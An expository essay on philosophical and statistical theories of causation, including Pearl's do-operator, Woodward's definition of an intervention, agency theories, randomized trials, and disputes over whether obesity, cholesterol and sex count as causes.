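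The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way around this. We hold fixed what the second gunman actually did, which was not to fire, and then change what the first one does. The victim then lives if the first gunman doesn't fire, so his shot caused the death. By the same test, the second gunman's not firing didn't contribute to the death, because if we hold fixed the first gunman's shot, the victim dies whatever the second does.

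In the linear example we could hold Z at any value, because Y always fell by 6 for each unit increase in X. Here the value we choose matters, because if we hold the second gunman (B) to firing, what the first gunman (A) does makes no difference to whether the victim survives. To show that the victim's survival listens to the first gunman in general, we need only one value of B at which A matters. To test whether his shot caused this particular death, we hold B at its actual value.

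The test doesn't work for every case. If both gunmen fire at once and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim, then with one gunman's action held fixed, the victim dies whatever the other does. By this test, neither shot caused the death. According to the encyclopedia, accounts of this kind handle many of the standard counterexamples but not all.

Geneticists face the same problem. Suppose one group of genes, G1, produces a trait, and another group, G2, is normally inactive but takes over if G1 stops working.

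| What the geneticist does | G1 | G2 | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | active | inactive | present |
| Switches off G1 | inactive | active | present |
| Keeps G2 inactive | active | inactive | present |
| Switches off G1 and keeps G2 inactive | inactive | inactive | absent |

A geneticist who interfered with only one group at a time would see the trait every time and might conclude that neither group affects it. Interfering with both groups shows that this is wrong. Comparing that experiment with the third row shows what G1 does when G2 can't compensate, and comparing it with the second row shows what G2 does when G1 is off.

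If changing X produces no change in Y, that is fairly weak evidence that there is no arrow from X to Y. It shows that X has no total effect on Y in the conditions of the experiment. If Y does change, that is better evidence, as long as the method of changing X didn't affect Y in some other way. It shows that some route leads from X to Y, though it may pass through other variables.

### Does Pearl hold a manipulability theory?

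Wiggling and listening agree once we allow ourselves to hold the other variables at any values we like. X makes a difference to the output of the function for Y exactly when there is some way of holding the other variables at which changing X changes Y. So no further example will show one without the other. We can still ask whether changing X changes Y because Y listens to X, or whether "Y listens to X" just means that changing X would change Y.

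The philosopher Michael Strevens understands a manipulability theory as one that makes facts about causation depend at least partly on facts about what one could use to manipulate what. It isn't enough for a theory to imply that causes are useful for manipulating their effects, since almost everyone agrees that they often are.

Peter Menzies and Huw Price explain causation in terms of agency. They say that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They think we understand agency from our own experience of doing things.

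Pearl's own view is harder to determine, though his 1996 lecture sounds like a manipulability theory. In it, he said that Y is a cause of Z "if we can change Z by manipulating Y", and he proposed treating causation as a summary of how things behave under interventions. He also said that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe, because nothing is left outside to intervene.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) wrote that manipulations in his framework are "merely convenient means of interrogating nature" and that causal relations exist independently of them. On this view, a variable is a cause because other variables respond to it, as height and hormone levels respond to sex. A modeler needs to consider only which variable listens to which, not what manipulations are possible. Pearl also thinks that randomized experiments get their authority from imitating do(x), and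 denies that do(x) gets its meaning from them.

These statements are more similar than they look. The 1996 definition goes on to describe manipulation as surgery, which we can't perform unless we already know which equation belongs to Y. So even in 1996, Pearl calculated the results of manipulation from mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Pearl among the manipulationists, but also notes that he defines interventions in terms of mechanisms, which he takes as primitive.

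By Strevens's criterion, Pearl did not hold a manipulability theory in 2018. He probably didn't hold one in 1996 either, though the first half of his definition, read alone, suggests that he did. The remark about the universe is the hardest to reconcile with this reading, because if causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes, it isn't obvious why they should disappear when nobody is left to intervene.

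### Does "listens to" explain anything?

"Y listens to X" may just be a friendlier way of saying "X causes Y". Pearl's discussion of fire and smoke somewhat supports this worry. He says that fire causes smoke, and not the reverse, because putting out the fire would stop the smoke while clearing the smoke wouldn't stop the fire. That is a claim about what wiggling each variable would do to the other, and someone who didn't already know it wouldn't learn it by asking whether the fire listens to the smoke.

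The worry is correct in that "listens to" is close to a synonym for "has as a direct cause" and doesn't define causation in non-causal terms. But "listens to" is more precise than the everyday word "causes", which can refer to either direct or total causes. When two influences cancel, "Does Y listen to X?" has a single answer, whereas "Does X cause Y?" does not. Once we also know the equations, we can calculate both the direct effect of −6 and the total effect of 0.

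In *The Ladder of Causation*, a draft chapter of their book, Pearl and Mackenzie suggest judging such ideas by what they let people do. They ask what someone with a causal model can work out that someone without one can't, rather than what causality is. They imagine a tribe planning a mammoth hunt. If the hunters consider taking nine people instead of eight, they can change that one number in their mental model and re-estimate their chances without rethinking everything else.

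Pearl made a similar point to Carroll against Lewis's theory of conditionals. To judge which possible world is most like the actual one, we would need a ranking of them all. Pearl objects that no mind or computer could store that ranking, whereas a list of which variables listen to which is short. He adds that people generally agree about what would have happened, which would be surprising if each had a private ranking of worlds. The storage argument is a good objection to Lewis's theory as an account of how people think, though Lewis could reply that he was only saying what makes conditionals true. The argument from agreement is weaker, because people could agree about which worlds are close for the same reasons that they agree about which arrows to draw.

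Surgery on X leaves intact any mechanism by which X affects Y. If we then use interventions to define what it is for X to affect Y, the definition looks circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Woodward tries to avoid the problem by defining an intervention on X without mentioning the link between X and Y. Pearl takes listening as primitive, so he doesn't need to do this, provided that he never uses interventions to define listening. But he can then explain what listening is only through examples and the comparison with a computer program.

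The listening metaphor can also mislead, because Pearl's rule does not require a signal to travel from one thing to another. Nor does it require a continuous process that transfers something like energy or momentum, as some philosophers think causation does. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, nothing has passed from the gardener to the plant. But the plant's survival depends on whether the gardener waters it, so watering is an input to the function for survival, and the failure to water can count as a cause of the plant's death.

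## How to tell a proper intervention from a misleading one

Manipulating X is a good test of whether X affects Y only if the manipulation has no effect on Y except through X. Even a deliberate manipulation can fail this condition. Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to define causation in terms of what people can do, and Woodward's definition of an intervention is largely a response to it.

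### Causes as means to an end

R. G. Collingwood in 1940 and Douglas Gasking in 1955 explained causes as ways of getting effects. Georg Henrik von Wright developed the idea in 1971, holding that p is a cause of q if we could bring q about by doing p, or prevent q by suppressing p. In *Taking Control*, a doctoral thesis on such theories, Strandin (2020) finds a similar idea much earlier in Thomas Reid, who suggested that causal power implies the power to choose otherwise.

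Menzies and Price argued in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They ask how probable B would be if someone brought about A from scratch, as a free act, and call this the "agent probability" of B given A. If it is higher than the ordinary probability of B, A is a cause of B. If the two are equal, any association between A and B is spurious.

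In the barometer model, storms come on three days in ten. If people push the needle to "storm" on days they pick for no particular reason, storms still come on about three in ten of those days. The agent probability equals the ordinary probability, which correctly implies that the needle isn't a cause of storms.

"Bringing about" is already a causal idea, so the definition looks circular. Menzies and Price reply that we learn what bringing about is from experience rather than from a definition. All of us, from an early age, have experience of "doing one thing and thence achieving another". Similarly, they say, a child can learn what it is for something to look red from a few samples, without first having a concept of red. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, adds that "experience" here means having done something rather than having watched it, as when a job advertisement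 asks for teaching experience.

### Two free actions that mislead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples. In one, an experimenter looks up the air pressure before she touches the barometer, and freely decides to push the needle to "storm" whenever the pressure is low. In a thousand days she does this about 300 times, and a storm follows every time. The agent probability of a storm is 1, while the ordinary probability is 0.3, so the theory implies that the needle causes storms.

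A stricter definition of freedom doesn't exclude the experimenter who looks up the pressure, because nobody is forcing the experimenter, and even an undetermined choice could still match the pressure. In 1991 Price seemed to suggest also requiring that the act not be correlated with other causes at work. This does exclude that experimenter, but, as the encyclopedia notes, the requirement has nothing to do with what people usually mean by acting freely.

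Menzies and Price's definition also doesn't exclude the other counterexample, a drug that does nothing. Suppose that 40 in 100 patients recover without treatment, and that 60 in 100 recover if a doctor gives them any pill, because they expect it to work. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug, so her choices are unrelated to how ill the patients are. Patients who take the drug still recover more often than the rest. By the definition, the drug causes recovery, though the same patients would have recovered just as often if the pill had contained only chalk.

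Strandin thinks the most important objection to agency theories is that A can meet their condition for causation without causing B. Strandin ranks this above the objections that the theories are circular and that they focus on human beings. That seems right, because we might accept a definition that was too centred on people if it sorted causes from non-causes correctly in the cases where people can act.

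### Woodward's conditions

Woodward's remedy is to describe the kind of change we need without mentioning freedom or people. Let X be the suspected cause, Y the suspected effect, and I whatever changes X. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- I takes over X completely, so that the previous causes of X no longer affect it;
- I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
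- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the route from I through X to Y.

Both counterexamples fail, for different reasons.

| Condition | Pushing the needle to match the pressure | Openly giving patients a pill |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over X | Met: her hand fixes the needle | Met, if patients take the drug only when she gives it to them |
| No side route from I to Y | Met: pushing a needle doesn't affect the weather | Not met: getting a pill raises hopes, which help recovery |
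| No cause of I reaches Y separately | Not met: low pressure prompts the push and also brings the storm | Met, if a coin toss decides who gets the pill |
| Other causes of Y unchanged | Met: the pressure stays the same | Not met: patients' hopes change |

The last condition overlaps with the ban on side routes, because anything that changes another cause of Y will usually change Y too. But it is a useful reminder of where to look for side routes.

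The phrase "with respect to Y" matters because the same action can be a good test for one outcome and a bad test for another. Handing out pills openly is a poor way to find out whether a drug helps people recover, because the hope it gives them can also affect recovery. Hope doesn't affect how much of the drug gets into their blood, so handing out pills openly is a good way to measure that.

Since the conditions don't mention people, a natural event can meet them too. If a falling branch jams the needle at "storm", and the branch didn't fall because of the weather, we learn as much from the next few days as we would from an experiment. Strandin points out that manipulations and interventions overlap, but neither category contains the other.

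### Randomization and blinding

Randomization solves the problem of the experimenter who looks up the pressure. If she tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to push the needle to "storm" or to "fair", her pushes no longer depend on the pressure. Storms then come on about three in ten days, whichever way she pushes the needle. In a drug trial, a coin toss stops doctors from giving the drug to the patients they think most likely to recover. This works because whatever makes a coin land heads has no influence on anyone's health. One group may still be healthier than the other by chance, especially in a small trial, so a reliable comparison requires larger or repeated trials.

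Randomization doesn't remove the effect of patients' hopes, so trials also use blinding. The patients who don't get the drug get a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient, and nobody tells either group which pill they have. In the example, 60 in 100 patients would recover in each group, and the apparent benefit would disappear.

In a blinded trial, handing patients a pill still raises their hopes, so it can still affect recovery other than through the drug. The coin toss that decides who gets the drug no longer can, because patients' hopes rise equally whether it lands heads or tails. The coin toss can therefore be a proper intervention on the drug, even though handing over a pill is not.

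Blinding the doctors also matters. A doctor who knows which patients have the drug may watch them more closely, and then the coin toss affects recovery through the doctor's attention. A subtler problem arises if the drug gives patients a dry mouth and they guess from this that they are taking the drug. Their hopes rise, and more of them recover. The coin toss is still a proper intervention by Woodward's conditions, because the extra hope comes from the drug. The trial correctly shows that the drug is a total cause of recovery, but it does not show that the drug's chemistry acts on the disease.

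Neither precaution ensures that patients take their pills. If the sickest ones stop, illness again influences who takes the drug, and the coin no longer fully determines X. Comparing the people who took the drug with those who didn't would then make the drug look better than it is. Comparing the groups assigned by the coin remains fair, but it measures the effect of being offered the drug, which may be smaller than the effect of taking it.

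Full control of X turns out not to be essential for learning about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines on "soft" interventions, which add a new influence on X without removing the old ones. Their example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of extra income on top of what they already have. To see why this works, suppose that education (C) raises both income (X) and a health score (Y), and write I for the extra income:

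X = C + I
Y = 2X + 3C

Before the experiment, I is 0 for everyone, so X = C and Y = 5X. People with one more unit of income score 5 points higher, but 3 of those points come from education. Substituting X = C + I into Y = 2X + 3C gives Y = 5C + 2I. If I is assigned at random, people with an extra unit of it have the same education on average as everyone else, so they score 2 points higher on average, which is the effect of income. This works even though education still affects income, because I changes income independently of education.

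### How Pearl's definition differs

Pearl defines an intervention as surgery, which means setting X to x and leaving every mechanism unchanged except the one for X. The definition doesn't specify what sets X or refer to a second variable, so whether an action is an intervention on X doesn't depend on which outcome we want to study.

Pearl's surgery criterion also rules out the two counterexamples. In the barometer model, surgery replaces the equation X = U, where X is the needle reading and U is the pressure, with X set to a constant. An experimenter who pushes the needle to match the pressure replaces the barometer's levers with her hand, but X still equals U, so she has not performed this surgery. Someone who openly hands out pills sets both the drug and the patients' hopes, so this action corresponds to surgery on both variables, not on the drug alone.

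Pearl's definition is sometimes stricter than Woodward's. Suppose that everyone who gets the drug also has to keep a diary, which has no effect on recovery. The trial interferes with a second mechanism, the one that determines whether people keep diaries, so under Pearl's definition, taken literally, it isn't an intervention on the drug alone. Under Woodward's conditions, the diary doesn't disqualify the trial when the outcome is recovery.

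In 2003 Woodward published his own theory in *Making Things Happen* and reviewed Pearl's *Causality* in *Economics and Philosophy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a different definition of intervention from Pearl's, partly because P(y | do(x)) doesn't isolate the contribution of X, and partly because surgery has to leave intact any mechanism by which X affects Y, a requirement that threatens to make the account circular.

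In *Reply to Woodward* (2003), published in the same journal, Pearl thanks Woodward for explaining the book so clearly and welcomes the chance to clarify what he means by an intervention.

Circularity is only a minor problem for Pearl, because he takes "listens to" as primitive and intervenes on a model whose arrows are already in place. But Woodward asks how we could recognize an intervention before we know whether there is an arrow from X to Y, and anyone designing an experiment needs an answer to that.

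The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credits Christopher Hitchcock with an observation that supports Woodward. Suppose an equation links the moon's pull to the height of the tides. If setting a variable just means plugging in a value and calculating the rest, we can plug in a higher tide and calculate that the moon's pull must be stronger. But raising the tide wouldn't strengthen the moon's pull. Pearl avoids this mistake by writing the equation with the tide on the left, which means he has already decided that the moon's pull is the cause. Woodward's conditions give a reason for that decision, because some interventions on the moon's pull, whether or not anyone could carry them out, would change the tides, while no intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull.

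### Is Woodward's definition circular too?

Woodward's conditions all use causal language, since they specify what "affects" Y, what "causes" I and what "takes over" X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics who called such theories circular had, if anything, understated their case. An intervention must cause a change in X and also stand in the right causal relations to several other things, so nobody can use the concept of an intervention to reduce causal claims to non-causal ones.

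Woodward replies that the conditions for an intervention don't refer to the link between X and Y. To trust the blinded trial, we need to know that the coin toss determines who gets the drug, that it has no other influence on recovery, and that nothing influences both the coin and recovery. We can know all this without knowing whether the drug works. If we then find an association, such as more frequent recovery in the group that got the drug, we can draw a causal conclusion that we hadn't assumed. The encyclopedia adds that there must be a way to describe interventions that allows this, because people do learn about causes from experiments. They couldn't if they had to know how X affects Y before they could tell whether they had done an experiment.

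This answers the charge that the definition is useless, but it is less convincing as an answer to someone who wants to know what "cause" means. For example, on Woodward's account, the assumption that the coin toss has no other influence on recovery means roughly that recovery wouldn't change if we intervened on the coin toss while other interventions held the drug fixed. Those interventions have to meet the same conditions, which are also about causes and have to be explained in the same way, and so on. A researcher can stop when she reaches something she already knows about coins, but that doesn't complete the definition, which still explains "cause" by using the idea of a cause.

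Strandin argues that Woodward's account is viciously circular if it is meant to define causation. He considers whether it could still work as an inductive definition, which starts from basic cases and builds up the rest by a rule, or as an implicit definition, which fixes the meaning of a word by listing statements that it has to make true. He concludes that it doesn't succeed as either. He also thinks that repairing the older agency theories, so that their condition is sufficient for causation, would make them viciously circular in the same way.

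He keeps a sufficient condition, roughly that if Y changes under a proper intervention on X, then X causes Y. He thinks this condition is true and explains why we learn things from experiments that we don't learn from watching. But he calls it a theory of intervention, not a theory of causation. He also thinks we can do without a definition of causation, because we are acquainted with it through manipulating things.

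The reply seems to show that we can test a causal claim without assuming the answer, which is all an experimenter needs, but not that causation consists in what happens under interventions. Woodward could accept much of this, since he never set out to reduce causation to something else.

Price now prefers a different way out. He agrees that causation can't be built out of agency, because agency is itself a kind of causation. But he wants to explain how people come to use causal words, not what causation is made of. That explanation only requires that our ancestors were agents. They didn't need to think of themselves as agents, so they didn't need a causal concept before they could acquire one. This avoids the circle, though Price acknowledges that someone could still complain that he hasn't said what causation is.

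### When the prediction can't fail

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that the circularity can also cause trouble in practice. In its example, Omar and Sofia disagree about how to test a model. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure there is no confounder but doesn't know which causes the other. Sofia says that A causes B.

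In Sofia's model, B equals A plus independent noise, so holding B at 5 will leave A averaging 0. In the rival model, A equals half of B plus noise, so holding B at 5 will move the average of A to 2.5. To test the models, Omar does something that holds B at 5 and finds that A is always exactly 1, which neither model predicts. Sofia says that he must have interfered with A as well, and asks him to change B without changing the distribution of A. He tries something else, A averages 0, and she declares that she was right.

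But her prediction couldn't have failed, because she would have rejected any action that changed A. A supporter of the rival model could protect their prediction in the same way, by rejecting every action that didn't move the average of A to 2.5.

To analyse the mistake, Jørgensen and colleagues separate actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations on a model. An "interpretation" is a rule for which actions count as which interventions. Sofia in effect counts an action as a given intervention if and only if its results match what her model predicts for that intervention. Under this rule, every model that fits the observational data passes every possible experiment.

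One might hope to avoid the rule by laying down some sensible requirements for interpretations. The paper considers these four:

- If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we have chosen to model.
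- If an action creates associations that the diagram rules out, it doesn't count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for any action that changes the data, a rule that meets all four requirements gives the same verdicts as Sofia's. So if we want experiments to be able to refute models, we have to give up at least one of the requirements.

Woodward's conditions rightly conflict with the rule that an action counts as an intervention whenever its results match the prediction. In the placebo case, suppose a model predicts that the drug raises recovery from 40 to 60 in 100, and hope alone happens to have exactly this effect. Handing out pills openly would then produce the predicted results, but it would not be a proper intervention on the drug, because it also affects recovery through hope.

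One alternative that Jørgensen and colleagues explore is to accept only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes entirely. In a made-up example, each unit of LDL cholesterol adds 2 to a heart-disease score and each unit of HDL cholesterol subtracts 1. Someone who records only total cholesterol finds that the score rises by half a point per unit, and draws an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease. An action then raises LDL by one unit, which raises total cholesterol by 1 but raises the score by 2 instead of the predicted half point. Under Sofia's rule, a defender of the model could say that the action must also have altered the mechanism for heart disease. The stricter rule doesn't allow this defense, because the score still varies with cholesterol and so has not been cut off from its supposed cause. The experiment therefore refutes the model.

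Another proposal is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. Suppose researchers pay inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the volunteers start exercising hard to make up for it. Smoking and exercising isn't the simplest way to take up smoking, so the study doesn't count as a test of what smoking does to the heart.

This gives a sensible answer here, but it depends heavily on what "simplest" means. In another of the paper's examples, a player can go left or right, and two of the three places on the left win a point while the third loses one. According to one model, going left wins two times in three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random, the model is correct. If it is to take the fewest steps, the player always ends up at the losing place and the model is wrong.

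Under Woodward's conditions, it matters why the smokers exercised. If the study's organizers or the payment prompted them, the intervention affected their hearts by a route other than smoking. If smoking itself worried them into exercising, the exercise is part of smoking's total effect, and the researchers should include it unless they want to know what smoke does to the heart directly. The conditions don't require everything else to stay the same, which would be impossible because people who take up smoking also take smoking breaks and carry lighters.

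Even with Woodward's conditions, a supporter of the rival model could claim that whatever Omar did to B also changed A by just enough to hide B's influence. Jørgensen and colleagues emphasize that every refutation depends on some assumption about which actions count as interventions. Scientists in established fields often share these assumptions without stating them, but Jørgensen and colleagues warn that a language model proposing experiments for these scientists to run may not share them.

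The remedy is to judge the intervention by evidence other than its effect on Y. Omar could flip a coin to decide when to hold B at 5, and he and Sofia could agree beforehand on what would show that his method also affected A other than through B. In a drug trial, researchers can record who took their pills and, before anyone knows who will recover, ask patients which pill they think they have.

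## How to read claims about causes nobody can manipulate

Researchers can randomly assign people to take a pill, but not to be obese. They can assign people to diets or exercise classes, but these may affect health in ways other than changing weight. Doctors and journalists still say that obesity shortens life, and scientists make similar claims about cholesterol, sex and race.

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only treatments can be causes, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, explains that Holland separated treatments from attributes. A treatment, such as a drug or a diet, is something we can define and change independently of the person who gets it. An attribute, such as race or obesity, is part of what the person is like, and we can't change it without changing other things about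 them.

### The dispute over obesity

Many studies have found that obese people die younger. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that these studies don't address a clear causal question. The studies usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. But they don't specify how people's BMI would change, and different ways of changing it may lead to different lifespans, even if they produce the same BMI.

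Suppose Ann has a BMI of 29 and would live to 80 if nothing changed. She could lower her BMI to 25 by exercising and live to 83. She could lower it to 25 with a drug that affects only her weight and live to 82. Or she could lower it to 25 by taking up smoking, which would suppress her appetite, and live to 74. So the question "How long would Ann live if her BMI were 25?" seems to have three answers.

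*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) quotes Hernán and Taubman as calling the outcome at a given BMI "too vague a concept" when we don't know how each person reached that BMI. If they are right, we can't say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year. Hernán writes on his website that the effect of obesity on mortality isn't a good scientific question.

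Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce object that this would also stop high blood pressure, high cholesterol and being male from counting as causes, though epidemiologists have studied such states with great success. *Types of causes*, an *Educational note* for epidemiologists, adds that a study of obesity would look much like a study of exercise, since both would follow people from age 20, record changes and adjust for confounders.

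That similarity suggests that exercise has the same problem as obesity, because an hour of exercise a day could mean swimming or running. It doesn't show that both studies produce a meaningful number. Defenders of the strict approach say that an intervention needs to be well defined but doesn't need to be humanly feasible. Replying to their critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) reasonably ask what makes an intervention well defined.

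### Consistency: assumption or theorem?

Hernán and Taubman put their objection in terms of consistency, a rule that connects what happened with what would have happened. Write Yₓ for the value that Y would have if X were x. The rule is:

If X is in fact x, then Y is in fact Yₓ.

Under the consistency rule, if Ann's BMI is in fact 25 and she lives to 83, then she would live to 83 if her BMI were 25. The rule can fail in the statistician Donald Rubin's approach, where "if her BMI were 25" refers to a treatment that somebody assigns. If the treatment is a drug but Ann reached 25 by exercising, she might in fact live to 83 but would have lived to 82 with the drug. Rubin therefore had to assume consistency.

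It is a theorem of Pearl's theory that setting X to the value it already has leaves Y unchanged. Suppose X equals 25 in the solution of Ann's model. Surgery replaces the equation for X with X = 25 and leaves the other equations as they were. The old solution satisfies all of these equations, so if the altered model has only one solution, it must be the old one, and Y stays the same.

*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) notes that people have treated consistency as an axiom, a definition, a theorem and an assumption, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) says the debate continues. The first paper helpfully suggests treating consistency as an exclusion restriction, which assumes that the way X came about has no separate effect on Y. This is close to Woodward's requirement that an intervention on X affect Y only through X.

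We still need that assumption under Pearl's theorem, but we make it when we draw the diagram. If we draw separate arrows from exercise and smoking to Ann's lifespan, her three lifespans are no longer inconsistent, because they come from different values of the other inputs. If we leave those arrows out, consistency still holds in our model, but the model is wrong about Ann. So although Pearl is right that consistency can't fail inside a structural causal model, somebody still has to check whether the method of losing weight matters, as Hernán and Taubman say.

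### Pearl's reply

In his 2018 reply to Hernán and Taubman, Pearl agrees that the risk of death depends on whether people lose weight through diet or through exercise, but denies that this makes the effect of obesity undefined. On his account, do(obesity = x) stands for the smallest change that would make obesity equal x, whatever brings it about. He imagines "Lady Nature" adding a little fat to a certain muscle and touching nothing else, so that the rest of the body responds to the fat as it always has.

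Pearl gave an example on his blog in 2015 to explain why we can predict the result of such a change. A group of people watch a leader and step to the right or left, depending on which hand the leader raises. The leader chooses a hand by looking at a thermometer and a barometer. If we whisper to the leader to ignore the instruments and raise the right hand, we can predict that everyone will step to the right, because they respond only to the hand. If we shout, they may respond to the shout as well. The do operator represents an intervention without such side effects, like the whisper, though most real interventions are more like the shout.

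We can separate Ann's case in the same way. Suppose each unit of BMI shortens her life by half a year, so losing four units adds two years no matter how she loses them.

| How Ann loses four units of BMI | Years gained through lower weight | Years gained or lost in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| A drug that affects only weight | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smoking | 2 | −8 | −6 |

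The effect of do(BMI = 25) is two years, as shown in the first column of numbers. Pearl doesn't object to also asking for the effect of exercise, which is three years. He would write it as do(exercise), or invent a new symbol for changing obesity by a particular means.

Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, prove that an intervention on a cause of obesity has the same effect as do(obesity) if it works only through obesity. If it also works in other ways, do(obesity) captures only part of its effect, so a trial that assigned people like Ann to exercise would find a gain of three years, not two. If every cause of obesity that we can change also has its own effect on cancer, we cannot learn how much cancer obesity causes just by comparing the groups in a trial. We would also have to compare people with the same values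 of those other causes.

Pearl's best-known analogy is tyre pressure. The pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n of a gas obey the law PV = nRT, where R is a constant. We can change V, T or n directly, but we can change P only by changing at least one of the others. Tyre pressure still affects how bumpy a ride is. Pearl makes the same point about blood pressure, asking why doctors would measure it if it had no effects.

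This is a good argument against Holland's slogan. But the analogy works because a tyre at a given pressure gives much the same ride whether we pumped in more air or left it in the sun. We can't assume that a body at a given BMI behaves the same however it got there, since a muscular person and a fat person can have the same BMI. Pearl agrees that BMI is only a rough proxy, and says that obesity should ideally be described by a list of many factors. So his defence applies to the effects of obesity, properly described, but may not apply to the effects of BMI.

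### What does it mean to set total cholesterol?

Total cholesterol, an example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, is harder for Pearl. It combines harmful LDL with protective HDL. In their invented numbers, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one is high. The numbers for a population of 1,000 are as follows.

| HDL | LDL | Total | People | Risk of heart disease |
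|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 480 | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 120 | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 320 | 80% |
| High | High | High | 80 | 30% |

Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could raise or lower the number of cases, depending on how we do it. If we did nothing, there would be 484 cases. If we adjusted LDL and left HDL alone, the 200 people with high HDL would have a 10% risk and the 800 with low HDL an 80% risk, so we would expect 660 cases. If we adjusted HDL and left LDL alone, the 400 people with high LDL would have an 80% risk and the 600 with low LDL a 10% risk, so we would expect 380 cases.

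Asking for the smallest change doesn't help. Someone whose HDL and LDL are both low can reach a medium total by raising either one by the same amount. Raising HDL lowers the risk from 40% to 10%, while raising LDL increases it to 80%.

We could instead apply surgery literally. If the model includes the equation Total = HDL + LDL, surgery deletes it, sets the total to medium and leaves HDL and LDL as they were. Heart disease depends on HDL and LDL, so it doesn't change. But the variable we set is no longer the sum of HDL and LDL, so the intervention is like writing a different number on the patient's chart. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) proposes keeping the sum as a constraint that no intervention can break. To raise the total, we then have to choose at least one component to disconnect from its usual causes.

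A randomized trial would not reveal the problem. Researchers would get one clear answer from a diet that changed LDL and another from a diet that changed HDL. As Spirtes and Scheines point out, nothing in either trial would show that the result depended on the choice of diet. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), trials of real diets did conflict in this way, with some finding that higher total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease and others finding that it lowered the risk.

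Spirtes and Scheines think it would be honest to report the whole range from 10% to 80%, to weight the possibilities by how likely each one is, or to say "can't tell". Pearl can accept the first option. He says that an instruction like "paint the wall red or blue" leaves the action partly unspecified and generally has a range of results, not a single one. Setting total cholesterol to medium is this kind of instruction. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) suggests making modellers say how they would carry out each intervention. If they would only ever use a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, it may be safe to talk about total cholesterol.

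In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. The risk is 10% if the total is low, 30% if it is medium and 80% if it is high. Setting the total to medium then gives a risk of 30% whichever component we change, so for heart disease, total cholesterol now behaves like tyre pressure. For another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone, it still matters which component we change. Whether total cholesterol is a proper cause therefore depends on which effect we are asking about.

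### VanderWeele's middle position

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele offers a definition that fits these cases well. According to VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"*, a hypothetical intervention that sets X to x is well defined for an outcome Y if, for each person, three things together settle what Y would be: the fact that X is x, the state of the rest of the universe, and the laws of nature. (They may settle only the probabilities of different values of Y.)

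On Pearl's account, X can cause Y even if nobody can change X. We can easily imagine one gene variant being different and everything else being the same, even if we can't edit the gene. But if we imagine a town being 40 degrees instead of 30, we also have to imagine different winds, a different air pressure or different weather in the next town, and it isn't clear which.

VanderWeele thinks human actions often seem clearer because we can easily imagine someone acting differently while nothing else changes. But actions can be ambiguous too. "Take pill A" doesn't specify whether to take it in the morning or the evening, which may matter for some patients. Precision is a matter of degree. An intervention may determine whether someone's blood pressure is above 130 without determining its exact value.

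He also explains what researchers may be estimating when they ignore the ambiguity. In the first cholesterol example, 268 of the 440 people with a medium total get heart disease (61%). This figure is an average of 10% and 80%, weighted by how many people reached a medium total in each way. It correctly describes those people, but no single way of setting the total would give everyone a 61% risk.

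Pearl considers VanderWeele's definition compatible with the do operator but rejects what VanderWeele says about temperature. He says we should hold fixed the wind, the air pressure and everything else that influences the temperature, change the temperature alone and see what happens. This works if the other factors are ordinary causes of the temperature. It is less clear what to do when a law ties them to the temperature. For example, if a fixed amount of air in a fixed space gets warmer, its pressure rises. To keep the pressure the same, we have to let some air out or give it more room, and those could have different effects. VanderWeele seems right that such cases need a fuller description.

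### Sex and race

Pearl counts sex as a cause because the values of other variables respond to it. Whether a sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome is much like a coin toss, so nature comes close to running the experiment, and it is fairly clear what it would mean for a particular conception to have resulted in the other sex. The total effect of sex on height would include effects through every later step, such as how parents feed boys and girls.

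Direct effects are harder to estimate than total effects. Dong considers the effect of sex on people's choice of college subject. We may be able to estimate the total effect, but Dong doubts that we can use existing data to estimate the effect with sexist attitudes held fixed, because the data all come from societies in which such attitudes are always present.

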